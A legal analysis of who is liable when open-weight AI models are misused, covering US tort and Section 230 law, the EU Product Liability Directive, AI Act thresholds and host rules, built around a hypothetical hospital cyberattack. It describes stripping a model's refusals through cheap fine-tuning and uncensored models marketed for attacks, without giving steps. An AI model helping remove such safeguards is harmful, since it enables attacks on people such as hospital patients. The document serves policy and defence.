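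A 1996 federal statute on food donations suggests that the law does not already exempt gifts from liability. The statute protects people who donate food in good faith, except in cases of gross negligence or intentional misconduct, and donors would not have needed that protection if gifts were already exempt. Congress could protect publishers of free weights in the same way, but it has not done so.

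There are still good reasons for some caution about imposing liability for free releases. Someone who gives a model away cannot add the cost of insurance to the price, as a company selling a product can. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, warns that the threat of liability can deter "useful, reasonable design as well as the unreasonable". A small laboratory might stop publishing because it cannot afford to defend even one weak lawsuit.

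These objections affect how much care the law should demand, but they don't show that it should demand none. A jury can weigh the benefits of a free release when it decides whether the publisher acted reasonably. It can also consider whether the release was actually charitable, since many publishers use free weights to attract customers to their paid services.

### Are weights a product?

If weights are a product, F could also claim that A's model had a defective design, which could make F's case easier to prove. Under one of California's tests, F would need to show only that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. A would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

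The third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things can also count if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Courts have disagreed for years about whether software is a product.

The most important AI ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with its chatbots. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) explains that the federal court in Florida treated the app as a product where her claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". This early ruling decided whether the lawsuit could continue, and no appeal court will review it because the parties agreed to settle in January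 2026.

Later cases have not settled the question. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Instagram and YouTube negligent in a case about social media addiction. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the jury did not consider the product liability claims because the judge had decided that social media platforms are not products.

The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, whose son also killed himself, argue that ChatGPT is a defective product, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Their lawsuit is now part of a coordinated group, the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). McWaters and Stubblefield see that name as a further sign that courts are willing to accept such claims. The name is weak evidence, because an order coordinating lawsuits does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In April 2026, a federal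 judge also let a claim over a murder and suicide proceed, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he was ruling on whether to wait for similar cases in state court.

Even if these claimants win, publishers of open weights could argue that their own cases are different. Character.AI is a finished application whose maker designed the interface and the tools for creating characters, could check users' ages, and could change the service at any time. A file of weights does nothing until someone loads it into other software, and D made most of the choices about how E would use it. The court in *Garcia* also based the company's duty partly on its ability to control the risk, which A lost when it published the weights.

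In another way, weights resemble a traditional product more than a chatbot does. Choi notes that it is unclear whether AI counts as a product when teams continually manage it. Nobody manages a downloaded file for its users. It leaves the publisher in finished form and stays the same unless someone changes it, like a lawnmower or a drill.

A model can also be a component of someone else's product. The maker of a component is generally liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker substantially helped build it into a finished product that is defective. Garcia was able to pursue Google on a theory of this kind. A publisher that only posts its weights online does not help build anyone's application, so F would have to show that the model was defective when A released it.

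The defect would be hard to identify. Security testers might want the same ability that E misused, and A could argue that removing it would make the model useless to them. F would need to propose a design that would have prevented this attack while keeping most of the model's value. Stronger refusals would probably not qualify unless they could withstand people like B.

### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

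A model's publisher could argue that publishing weights is like publishing a book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms they had picked. A federal appeals court ruled for the book's publisher. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. The court feared that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas.

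The court distinguished the mushroom book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, and the book to one on how to use a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), by contrast, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not bar murder victims' families from suing a publisher. A contract killer had murdered three people after following detailed instructions in *Hit Man*, a book published by Paladin. For the sake of argument, Paladin accepted that it had intended to help criminals and that its book had helped this one. It settled after the ruling.

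*Rice* is of limited help to F because the court relied heavily on Paladin's intent and on how few other uses the book had. The court warned that the First Amendment might sometimes protect a publisher that merely knew or could foresee that someone would misuse its information. A knew of a danger, but there is no sign that it wanted anyone to attack a hospital.

F would do better to argue that weights are more like the compass than the book about it. Nobody reads a file of weights to learn what its publisher thinks. American courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas, as in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). But no person writes a model's weights, and hardly anyone can interpret them. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

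This could depend on what the model did for E. The model functioned as a tool if it ran the commands that broke into the network, but was closer to a manual if it only explained how break-ins work and E did the rest. The same argument is under way in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, in which a widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has told the court the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has also argued it could not have known what the gunman planned. OpenAI ran the service the gunman used, so A would find that argument easier to make about E. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what others post, matters more to C than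 to A, because the model is A's own work.

### Did A aid E's crime?

Someone who aids and abets a wrong can be liable along with the person who commits it, but carelessness is not enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute. The family said the companies knew that the group used their services to recruit and raise money. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the Islamic State the same services as everyone else, and the family had not shown that the companies consciously and culpably took part in the attack.

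The court took a similar approach in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico accused American gun makers of aiding illegal sales to its drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, and Mexico relied on an exception for companies that knowingly break gun laws. The court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting, which would have required the makers to join in the illegal sales and want them to succeed. Knowing that some dealers would sell to criminals, and doing too little to stop them, was not enough.

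Both decisions interpreted federal statutes, but the court drew on general principles that state courts also use. Those principles make this claim against A very weak, because A offered the same files to everyone and had never heard of E. The claim would be stronger if A had advertised the model on a forum for ransomware gangs, or had learned of E's plan and then helped E get the model working.

Neither decision prevents F from suing for negligence, which does not require A to have wanted or known about E's crime. But the decisions may still influence judges deciding whether A owed a duty, because in both cases the court was reluctant to hold general suppliers liable for the crimes of a few customers.

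### What can A's licence do?

Open-source licences usually provide the files "as is", without any warranty, and disclaim the publisher's liability for damage. Such terms can be effective between A and those who accept the licence. If the model performs badly and D loses customers, D will probably have no claim. Contracts have long governed American software in this way, although *How should AI liability work* describes its "liability shield" as beginning to crack.

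F accepted no licence, and two parties cannot waive the rights of a third. Under the third Restatement, a disclaimer by the seller of a new product does not defeat an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury, even if the injured person is the buyer who agreed to the disclaimer.

A licence can also prohibit uses such as cyberattacks. If B or D breaks that rule, A may be able to sue for breach of contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that breaking certain conditions of an open-source licence can also infringe copyright. It is uncertain whether that applies to weights, because copyright protects human authorship and training generates the weights automatically.

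The prohibition could help or hurt A against F. It shows that A disapproved of attacks, but also that A anticipated that someone might try one. A ban that A never tried to enforce would probably impress a jury less than a practical precaution.

A licence may also include an indemnity, a promise by the user to cover the publisher's costs if someone else sues. Meta's Llama licences contain one. If A's licence did too, and a court ordered A to pay F, A could try to recover the money from B or D. A would still have to pay F, and an indemnity from a hobbyist is worth very little.

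### How strong is F's claim?

F would probably lose against A on these facts. In a state that takes a broad view of duty, a judge might well let the negligence claim proceed, because A knew about both the danger and the modification that would expose it. F would then most likely fail to prove factual cause, unless there is good evidence that E needed this particular model and that a reasonable precaution would have stopped the attack. The design claim is even weaker, and the aiding and abetting claim is close to hopeless.

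Fairly small changes in the facts could alter that assessment.

| If the facts were different | Effect on F's claim against A |
|---|---|
| D's records show that E failed with other models and succeeded with this one | Much stronger on factual cause |
| A's staff proposed a cheap precaution and managers refused it to save time | Stronger on breach, with a chance of punitive damages |
| A promoted the model to people who wanted to commit crimes | Much stronger, and aiding and abetting becomes realistic |
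| A gave hospitals early access and explained its decision to publish | Much weaker on breach |
| B taught the model to attack networks, which it could not do before | Much weaker on proximate cause |
| Several equally capable models were already available | Weaker on breach and factual cause |

Even if F won, A might not have to pay the full amount. Jurors can divide responsibility among everyone at fault, including E. Suppose they award $10 million and assign 10% of the fault to A. In some states, A would owe $1 million. In other states, F could collect the full $10 million from A, and A would then have to seek contributions from the others at fault. F therefore has more reason to sue A in those states, especially if nobody can find E and B has no money.

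## How does European law divide liability for published weights?

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a commercial publisher will be strictly liable if a defect in its model injures someone, even if the publisher gave the weights away. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any business, but a company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. The directive makes claims easier to prove and does not reduce compensation when a criminal was also at fault. But the injured person must still show that the model was defective, which is difficult when the model did what its user asked.

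### When the new rules apply

The new directive covers products that first reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date from December 9. A 1985 directive still governs older products, but it does not mention software, so it may not cover models. The new directive does not specify whether each download of an old model counts as a new product.

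Directives take effect through national law, which the 27 member states have until December 9 to pass. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its act on October 8, and the official gazette published it on October 27, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small Austrian businesses. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on December 4. At least four states have therefore passed their laws, and others may have done so since the summer.

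If a country misses the deadline, F could not normally rely on the directive itself against a private company. The country's courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and F might have a claim against the state for the delay.

### Are weights a product, and which losses count?

In the European Union, the signed text of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes software a product, whether a company supplies it as a download or as an online service. American courts still dispute this question. The directive's recitals, numbered explanations that help courts interpret the articles but are not rules themselves, list AI systems as an example of software and treat the providers of those systems as manufacturers.

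The recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software". A could argue that a file of weights is just information. F could reply that the recitals treat software as a product because it can cause damage when it runs, and people run weights instead of reading them. F seems to have the better argument, although no court has yet applied the new rules. Even if weights alone are not a product, they can be a component of one, because a component may be "tangible or intangible".

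Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. F's injury qualifies. The hospital could not recover its lost income or the cost of restoring patient records. G, the honest operator whose customers had their passwords stolen, could not use the directive either. The stolen passwords would not count as lost data, because the recitals distinguish a leak from destruction or corruption.

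### When is a model defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large may expect, taking into account the product's design, instructions, foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements.

A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a publisher can't avoid liability by listing every imaginable danger in a model card. For the same reason, A's silence matters less under European law than in an American failure-to-warn claim. F has to show that the model itself was defective.

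That is fairly easy for the hidden password flaw. Suppose a hospital uses a device containing the flawed model to set drug doses, and an intruder exploits the flaw to change a patient's dose. The recitals mention a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, and patients can expect a medical device not to reveal its passwords.

It is harder to call a model's ability to attack hospitals a defect. A kitchen knife is not defective because someone can stab a person with it. The directive takes foreseeable misuse into account, but its recitals give examples such as a machine operator losing concentration or a child misusing a product. They also describe foreseeable use as resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". E's attack was predictable, since A had tested for it, but it was not lawful.

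F could reply that the word "lawful" appears only in a recital, in a passage about obvious malfunctions, while the directive's articles require courts to consider all the circumstances. F could also argue that the model was less safe than the law required, and therefore defective, if it carried systemic risk that A failed to reduce as the AI Act requires. Nobody yet knows whether courts will treat the AI Act's duties for models as product safety requirements for this purpose.

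### Evidence and presumptions

Many European countries give claimants little access to a defendant's documents. The directive lets a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can also make the defendant compile or organise evidence in a new document. F could therefore ask for A's test results, perhaps with an explanation of what they mean. Reed Smith warns that disclosure may extend to advice from a company's in-house lawyers, which many member states do not treat as privileged.

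If A refused to comply, the court would presume that the model was defective. It would presume the same if F showed that the model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If F proved a defect and the injury was typical of that defect, the court would presume that the defect caused the injury.

Another presumption is designed for complicated technology. If F still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link after disclosure, F need only show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example and add that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works. National courts often demand a high degree of probability, so this lower standard could help claimants significantly. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed even easier conditions for claimants,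 which may conflict with the directive.

A can still rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption for complicated technology may help F show that the model contributed to the attack, but A could argue that E would otherwise have used an equally good model. The presumption may give F little help against that argument, because whether E had an alternative doesn't depend on how A's model works internally.

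A publisher also gains little by choosing not to test. It can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the model, but the court considers the most advanced knowledge available, not what the publisher knew. Finland does not allow this defence. The defence wouldn't help A in any country, because A found the danger itself.

### When are free weights exempt?

The directive does not apply to "free and open-source software" developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, such software has openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve it. Posting it on an open repository does not put it on the market unless the posting is part of a commercial activity. Non-profit organisations are normally exempt too, unless they supply the software commercially.

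Giving software away for free is therefore not enough to exempt it. Under the directive, a business that supplies a product for free is still supplying it on the market, and the recitals give the example of products handed out in a sponsoring campaign. Januschewsky, a software developer, thinks a free tool on a company's website probably falls outside the exemption.

The directive does not address publishers who give away the weights but sell something related. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, has a similar exemption with more guidance. Under its recitals, software is commercial if the supplier charges more than cost for technical support, or intends to make money from the software by selling other services through a platform. Courts do not have to apply that guidance to product liability, but it is the most obvious source for them to consult.

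Under that approach, a company that releases weights to attract customers to its paid version of the model is probably acting commercially, so Moonshot AI would have trouble claiming the exemption. A company that charges for support only to cover its costs has a better case, and a university laboratory with nothing to sell has a very good one.

The recitals also treat software as commercial if the supplier provides it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A publisher that asks for an email address before a download probably keeps the exemption if it uses the address only for security notices, but may lose it if it also sends advertisements.

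Many open-weight models may not count as free and open-source software, because their licences prohibit some uses or their publishers keep the training code private. The AI Act's open-source exemption mentions weights, but the Product Liability Directive does not.

Losing the exemption this way does not by itself make a publisher liable. A manufacturer is liable only if it put the product on the market or into service, and both require a commercial activity. A university that bans commercial use may therefore lose the exemption but still escape liability, because it never supplied the model commercially. A company that releases the same weights as part of its business falls under the liability rules even if its licence is generous. The publisher has to prove that it did not put the model on the market, so it should keep records of why it released the weights.

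Suppose a university publishes weights non-commercially, and a company builds them into a medical chatbot that it sells. If a defect in the weights injures a patient, the company is liable and the university is not. The company chose to put the software on the market, and a manufacturer is responsible for the components it uses. The company also profits from the chatbot and can test the model or insure against the risk, whereas the university may earn nothing from the model. The company cannot use the directive to recover its costs from the university, so before building on the model, it should find out what the university tested.

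### Who else can be liable?

F does not have to prove that any of these parties was careless, but can claim against some of them only if others are unavailable.

| Party | When it can be liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the product | If the product is defective |
| Manufacturer of a component | If the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer included it or agreed to its inclusion |
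| Importer or authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service provider, such as a warehouse that ships goods | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and there is no importer or representative in the EU |
| Distributor | If F cannot identify any of the parties above in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplying distributor, within a month |
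| Online platform where consumers buy from traders | On the same conditions as a distributor, if consumers would reasonably think that the platform or someone under its control supplies the product |

Under the directive, the importer is whoever first puts a foreign product on the EU market. When a company in Beijing posts weights for anyone to download, that may be only the publisher itself. But the AI Act requires a foreign publisher of a model with systemic risk to appoint a representative in the EU, even if the model is open source. F could probably sue that representative, which may be easier than collecting money in China.

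A distributor here means anyone, other than the manufacturer or importer, who supplies the product on the market. A commercial site that offers weights for download could fit that definition. If the publisher is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there, the site may have nobody to name and could be liable itself. But the recitals recognise that the Digital Services Act protects platforms acting only as intermediaries, so it is uncertain how often F could succeed against a host. Denmark plans to keep a separate rule requiring distributors to prove that they did not make a defective product dangerous.

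If several parties are liable for the same injury, F can collect the full amount from any of them, and they can then divide the cost under national law. A licence that disclaims all liability has no effect on F's claim. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, even though copies of the weights may last much longer.

### When does a modifier become responsible?

Someone who substantially modifies a product "outside the manufacturer's control" and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Product safety rules may define which modifications are substantial. If they don't, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk or creates a different hazard, and also changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.

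In the example case, removing the refusals made A's model riskier, but B could argue that the modification was not substantial because A had tested that exact change and so foresaw it. Oddly, this argument becomes easier the more carefully a publisher studies how others might alter its model. The recitals describe the test more loosely and include changes to a product's "risk profile", so a court could still hold B responsible.

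The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and A's open licence lets anyone modify the model. If that general permission is enough, A could not defend itself by arguing that B introduced the defect after release. Under the recitals, merely failing to prohibit an added component is not consent, but an open licence gives express permission. The wording therefore does not rule out holding publishers liable for every stranger's changes because they chose an open licence, though that would be a strange result.

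A modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect is in a part of the product it did not affect. A company that refurbishes a car with new seats, for example, could show that it did not affect the faulty brakes. The rule is hard to apply to a model, because fine-tuning can change every weight slightly and leave no part unaffected.

The AI Act has a different test to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one and takes on documentation and other duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

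The model in the earlier example uses 100 billion weights per token and needed about 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold is a third of that, or 8 × 10^24. If B removes the refusals by fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total, the same rule of thumb gives 6 × 100 billion × 10 million, or 6 × 10^18 operations. This is less than a millionth of the threshold, and B would have to train on about 13 trillion tokens to reach it.

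In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous modifications need so little computing power. Gomes cites an experiment that undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. Modifications that greatly improve a model's abilities can also stay below the threshold. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes research in which most of the techniques studied for enhancing finished models improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training would have, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

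The threshold spares thousands of harmless modifiers from paperwork, and the Commission's AI Office expects it to cover very few modifiers. But it measures how much work someone did, not how dangerous the result is, so B could be a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive without having any duties as a provider under the AI Act. Williams and colleagues suggest combining specific criteria, such as computing power, with a general test of whether a modifier has reason to expect an unacceptable increase in risk. B would clearly be a candidate for the general test.

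### What national law still covers

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over negligence involving AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused what an AI system did or failed to do. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

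National law therefore still governs claims based on fault, which the Product Liability Directive expressly preserves. F could still sue a non-commercial publisher or modifier for negligence, but would have to prove carelessness and causation without the directive's presumptions. In Germany, section 823 of the Civil Code makes people liable for negligently injuring someone's body or health. France's Article 1240 covers harm caused by fault more generally, including purely financial losses, so G might have a better claim there.

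German courts also expect manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. In the *Honda* case (1986), a rider died after his motorcycle, fitted with another company's fairing, became unstable at high speed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer may have to watch for dangers created by other companies' accessories and warn about them. F could argue that A should have watched for versions of its model without refusals, especially since A knew what such versions could do.

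### F's claims against A, B, C and D

Suppose all four are in the EU and A released the model after the new rules took effect. If A published the weights outside any commercial activity, F has no claim against A under the directive. If A released them to promote a paid service, F can sue, and the main dispute will be whether the model was defective. A would argue that the model was safe until B removed the refusals. F would answer that refusals a hobbyist can remove were never adequate protection against such a dangerous ability, so the model was defective from the start.

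B is liable as a manufacturer only if it supplied the altered version commercially, so the directive would not cover an anonymous hobbyist who posted the file for free. C is fairly well protected because it can name A or B if either is a manufacturer under the directive. If neither supplied the model commercially, C may still avoid liability, since hosting non-commercial open-source software does not normally put it on the market.

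D is F's best target. It sells a software service, which counts as a product even though D did not train the model. D is responsible for the model it built into that service and cannot rely on the exemption for non-commercial suppliers. F could argue that the public is entitled to expect a commercial service to have at least basic protection against attacks on hospitals.

E's crime does not reduce what A or D owes F if F proves that a defect also caused the injury. Under the directive, A or D would owe the whole amount if liable, whereas in some American states A might owe only its own share. Poor security at the hospital would not reduce F's compensation either, because a patient is not responsible for the hospital's computers.

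The claim can still fail at an earlier stage because of the crime, if the court decides that the public cannot expect a general-purpose model to be safe in a criminal's hands. F would therefore be better off suing D first and asking the court for D's usage records. These may show which model E used, what the model did during the attack, and whether D could have stopped it.

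## What must sites that host weights do about dangerous models?

Sites that host weights generally don't have to search for dangerous models, and they can often leave one online after learning that it is dangerous. In the United States, a 1996 statute called Section 230 probably protects them from most lawsuits over models that other people upload, though no court appears to have decided this. European Union law requires hosts to respond to complaints about illegal content, but a model that is good at breaking into networks is not necessarily illegal. The firmest duties come from criminal law, mainly new offences about models made to produce sexual images.

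### Does Section 230 cover weights?

Under Section 230, courts may not treat the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. "Publisher" here means anyone who puts out content, not the organisation that trained a model. To use this protection, a host must show that:

- it provides an interactive computer service;
- the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information;
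- someone else provided that information.

Site C in the example case easily meets the first condition, because the statute covers any service that gives many users access to a server.

C probably meets the third condition too, since A and B produced the weights and C only stored them. But anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information also counts as its provider. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied protection to a site for people seeking shared housing because the site had required users to answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation. C plays no such role in creating information when it stores a model card that B wrote. It comes closer if it runs B's model for visitors, because its own computers then generate the output.

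The second condition is the hardest to apply to weights. Section 230 doesn't define "information", but a file of numbers is information in the ordinary sense, and courts have applied the statute to software. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), users lost cryptocurrency to a fake wallet program from Apple's App Store. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claims that blamed Apple for offering the program.

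F would rely instead on *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), a case about a headlamp that allegedly set a house on fire. Another federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon, because the claim was about a defective product, not anything Amazon had published. F could make the same argument about weights, because they injure people through what they do when someone runs them. But Amazon still won, because under Maryland law it had not sold the headlamp. C didn't sell anything either. F would therefore have to persuade a court that weights are a product and that a free host is responsible for distributing them.

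A complaint doesn't normally remove the protection. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone had posted offensive advertisements with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number, and Zeran argued that the company took too long to remove them after he complained. The court ruled against him, reasoning that if complaints created liability, sites would have an incentive to delete anything anyone objected to.

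Claims for broken promises and for failure to warn have avoided Section 230 because they did not depend on the site's role as a publisher. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the court let a woman pursue a claim based on an executive's alleged promise that Yahoo would remove fake profiles of her. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), two men had used a networking site for the modeling industry to lure women and rape them. The court held that Section 230 did not bar a claim that the site's owner knew of the scheme and should have warned users. F could argue that a host that knows of a dangerous model should at least post a warning on the model's page. F would still have to show that the host had a duty to warn and that the warning would have prevented the attack.

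Section 230 also has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property, the privacy of electronic communications and sex trafficking. None of them fits F's claim. The criminal exception lets federal prosecutors bring charges, but courts have generally not let private claimants use it. Because of the intellectual property exception, hosts follow a separate procedure for copyright complaints, which normally requires them to remove the material promptly to stay protected. A host may therefore respond faster to a company complaining of copied code than to a hospital complaining of a dangerous model.

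The statute also protects sites that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable, so if C deletes B's version, B is unlikely to win a lawsuit over it.

### The European notice procedure

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives hosts a narrower safe harbour. A host is not liable for users' illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and acts quickly once it does. In claims for damages, the host also loses protection once it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Hosts have no general duty to monitor what they store, and they don't lose the safe harbour merely by voluntarily looking for illegal content.

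Every host must let people report illegal content electronically. A full notice includes an explanation of why the content is illegal, the content's exact location, normally the sender's name and email address, and a statement that the sender believes the notice is accurate. The host must consider the notice carefully and tell the sender what it decided. If it restricts the content, it must tell the uploader why. All but the smallest platforms must also offer an appeal and suspend users who frequently upload manifestly illegal content.

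A notice gives the host actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Such recognition is realistic for an image of child abuse, but much less so for weights. Illegal content means information that breaks EU or national law, in itself or through an activity connected with it. No general EU rule prohibits publishing a model because it can help with cyberattacks.

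A's model is arguably illegal content because A ignored its duties under the AI Act, and the definition covers the sale of products that break EU rules. But to establish this, C would have to work out how much computing power A used, whether the model carries systemic risk and what A told the regulator. That goes well beyond what the Digital Services Act requires of a host reading a complaint.

The EU can designate platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. Hugging Face is probably too small to qualify. NVIDIA, the chip maker that has agreed to buy it, says more than 18 million people use the site worldwide, although the legal count can include visitors who never open an account.

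### Models that are illegal to supply

In the United Kingdom, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a "thing" for use in creating fake intimate images of people. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so it covers weights. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown.

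Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a more serious offence of possessing or supplying a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. But the Act still listed that offence as not yet in force on August 25, 2026.

Abuse images, including those made with AI, were already illegal in Britain, but models adapted to make them were not. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes an anonymous web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It says the new offence targets people who optimise models for abuse images and "will not criminalise AI developers". On that reading, the publisher of a general image model commits no offence merely because someone else could retrain it.

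Both offences have an exemption for hosts. A site is not guilty if a user outside its control uploaded the generator, the site didn't know what it was, and it promptly removed the generator or disabled access once it found out. So a site doesn't have to search its files, but it can't ignore a convincing report. If a company commits either offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too.

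American law deals mostly with abusive images rather than the models that can generate them. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but this requirement does not cover models. In 2025, Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly distribute software designed to create AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A host charged under such a state law could argue that Section 230 protects it, because the exception for criminal law covers only federal crimes.

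Some older laws against hacking tools could also apply to weights. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply any program or data believing that it is likely to be used in a computer crime. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise supplying programs designed or adapted primarily for such crimes, if the supplier intends someone to commit one. Neither law fits a general-purpose model well, but both fit much better if the uploader advertises the model for breaking into other people's systems.

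### What Hugging Face bans and what it hosts

Hugging Face's own rules are stricter than the law. The site bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, for the news site Transformer). It can remove content or suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to the site's terms. Another clause lets the site act case by case against content that the listed bans don't cover, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets no criteria and doesn't require the site to notify the uploader.

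In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 models with one such label, up from about 600 in 2024. These counts rely on uploaders' labels, so they will miss unlabeled versions. They may also include several copies of the same model.

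In early October, Hugging Face took down a model that its uploader had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still offered other unrestricted models, including one updated within the previous few days. Other accounts advertised models for attacks, and one claimed to have tested its model by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

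The word "designed" is part of the difficulty. Removing a model's refusals doesn't show that someone designed it for crime, since security testers and researchers also want models that answer every question. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told Transformer that it only "turns a model into an answering machine". That is a fair reason to keep many of the 6,500 online, but it doesn't justify keeping a model advertised for attacks when another with similar advertising was taken down.

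Hugging Face has had the same trouble with sexual content, where its rule is clearer. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly designed to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the site's policy. Britain's new offence covers similar models, so a host that fails to act on a report about one could risk prosecution.

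GitHub explains more fully how it decides. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* says the company looks at a project in context, including how it is configured and marketed. Applying that approach to attack models would at least let a host distinguish a general model without refusals from one marketed for attacks.

### Measures open to hosts

A host has several options short of deletion, though there is little evidence on how much any of them reduces misuse.

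*Gated downloads* require people to identify themselves, or wait for approval, before they can get the files. Hugging Face offers this but normally leaves the choice to the uploader. One of the unrestricted models that Stokel-Walker found only required users to accept conditions before downloading, which is unlikely to stop a criminal. Checking each applicant is more demanding, but a single dishonest applicant can defeat it. In February 2023 Meta offered a language model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network.

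GitHub uses a milder form of gating for harmful code. When someone uses the site to deliver malware in an attack, GitHub usually puts the files behind a login and removes them only as a last resort, according to its *Active Malware or Exploits*. The login interrupts automatic downloads but still lets researchers study the code.

*Labels of origin* show which model a version derives from. Hugging Face displays this information if the uploader supplies it. B could leave the field blank, but C could often find the parent model by comparing the files, because light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. A Hugging Face page also describes a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which uploaders add themselves to violent and sexual material, and a button that anyone can use to report a model.

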